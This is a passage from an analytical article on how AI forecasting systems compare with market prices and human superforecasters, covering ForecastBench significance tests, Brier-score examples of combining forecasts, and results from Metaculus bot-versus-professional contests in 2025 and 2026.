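Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. This test uses the market price from the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters were shown. The later price is harder to beat. The result is milder when entries are compared with the price shown, with 204 of 273 leaderboard entries scoring no higher than someone who repeated that price.

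Before the correction, two entries beat even the newer price, Cassi's best by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' by 0.017 (p = 0.017). About 90 of the 527 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would still look significantly better by chance.

Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because others had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters beforehand. The argument is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi because the institute singled out Cassi for leading the leaderboard, and Dominus's test includes the outcomes that put it in the lead.

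An entry that fails to beat the market price after correction for multiple tests may still have an advantage. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting a margin of 0.02 over a market price takes about 350 questions. The superforecasters had 57, and correcting for hundreds of tests makes detection even harder.

The claim of parity on market questions is uncertain. Cassi's margin over the market is 0.005 larger than the superforecasters', with a standard error of about 0.012 on that difference. Even if all the questions are independent, the results are compatible with a lead of 0.02 for either side. The comparison also assumes that beating the market was equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus found that entries typically do better relative to the market when its price is close to 50%, but adjusting for this changed the superforecasters' margin by only 0.0006.

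The index is a poor guide to progress. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and their margin over the market had not changed. The index fell because newly resolved questions were harder for the market to predict, which raised the constant in the formula. Forecaster B's Brier score changed for the same reason when only the mix of questions changed.

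### Losing to the price while adding to it

A forecaster can do worse than the market and still have information the market lacks. Suppose the market assigns the same probabilities as forecaster B to the hundred questions, 0.6 to 40 of them and 0.1 to the other 60. Forecaster D assigns 0.4 to 50 questions and 0.2 to the other 50. Each of D's groups contains 20 of the questions the market put at 0.6 and 30 of those it put at 0.1.

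| | D says 0.4 | D says 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price 0.6 | 14 of 20 resolve yes | 10 of 20 resolve yes |
| Price 0.1 | 6 of 30 resolve yes | 0 of 30 resolve yes |

D and the market are both calibrated, but D's Brier score is 0.20 and the market's is 0.15. Someone who sees both forecasts can forecast better than either one. D's forecasts are 0.1 above or below the base rate of 0.3, and adding that difference to the market's price gives 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which are the frequencies in the table.

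| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score against the base rate | Skill score against the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.21 | 0 | −0.40 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Someone who copies the price | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Someone who combines the price with D | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Scoring each forecaster separately makes the copier look far more informed than D. But D's forecasts would improve the decisions of someone who can already see the price, and the copier's would not. In the terms defined earlier, the combined forecasts have a positive informativeness gap over the price.

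A combined forecast has to weight each source suitably. A simple average of D's forecasts and the market prices scores 0.1575, slightly worse than the prices alone, because it pulls the market's well-founded 0.6 and 0.1 too far towards the middle.

*AIA Forecaster* reports that its system did worse than the market consensus on questions from heavily traded markets, but that combining the two did better than the consensus alone. Unless this result came from a lucky choice of weights or questions, the system must have had some information that the market price lacked. Some of the 442 ForecastBench entries that did worse than the market may also have had such information. A tester could check by choosing the weights for each combination on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

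A system that forecasts as well as people doesn't necessarily beat the base rate or add information to the market price. If people have seen the price and mostly agree with it, a system can match their scores by copying it, even if neither the people nor the system adds any information. The superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

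However, agreement with the market price doesn't prove copying. In one anonymous ForecastBench entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. About half of market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any well-informed forecaster should be close to the market on most of those. Dominus notes that outside developers don't say what information their systems received, so the forecasts alone can't show how the systems made them.

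Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper found that the system only matched the market and, by the system's own account, relied heavily on market-based forecasts. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a rate cut, while the market put the probability in the low 90s in percentage terms. The cut happened, but a 92% forecast would have had a squared error of only 0.0064, so one such success is weak evidence that superforecasters are better. The Federal Reserve normally makes only eight of these decisions a year, and many are easy to foresee.

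### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between bots and ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. The professionals answer some of the same questions as the bots, but the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, so they can't copy them. Unlike ForecastBench's superforecasters, the professionals answer current questions and can discuss them with each other. The bots can search the internet, so they may still find market prices on related events.

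In Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the spring contest had 99 questions that both sides answered. Metaculus ranked the bots on other questions and combined the best ten into a team, so luck on the shared questions could not affect who was chosen. For each question with a fixed set of answers, the team's score was

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability),

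using the probabilities that the two teams gave to the correct answer. A score of zero means a tie. The bots averaged −1.25, which means that their probability for the correct answer was typically about 1% lower than the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the average had been −20, or about 18% lower.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December 2026, reports that the bot team averaged −0.26, which again could not be distinguished from a tie.

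| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The improvement since 2025 is too large to be chance, but the change from spring to summer could be. The summer score's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either the professionals or the bots could have a real advantage of several points. The best individual professionals still did better than the best individual bots. Professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

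A team of all 274 summer bots averaged −12, far behind the best ten. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. Combining forecasts helps when each forecaster adds information, but weak forecasters can outweigh the good ones, as D does in a simple average with the market.

A head-to-head score compares the two teams only with each other, so two teams of base-rate forecasters would also tie. About two-thirds of the spring contest's yes-or-no questions resolved no, so a constant forecast of 33% would have had a Brier score of about 0.22. Scoring both teams against that constant would show how much information both have beyond the base rate. The professionals beat earlier bots by large margins, which suggests that they know more than base rates, but those bots may also have lost points through overconfidence.

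Results from another Metaculus contest support the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes one of the competing bots, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

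By November, the blogger Scott Alexander had concluded that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asked how far this success extends to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. An example is the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

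Progress in AI is also difficult to forecast, because past rates of progress have been a poor guide. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics before the end of the year, and it solved one in November. This miss alone doesn't prove that the forecasters were miscalibrated, since events given a 5% chance should sometimes happen. But a concept shift would produce a long run of misses in the same direction.
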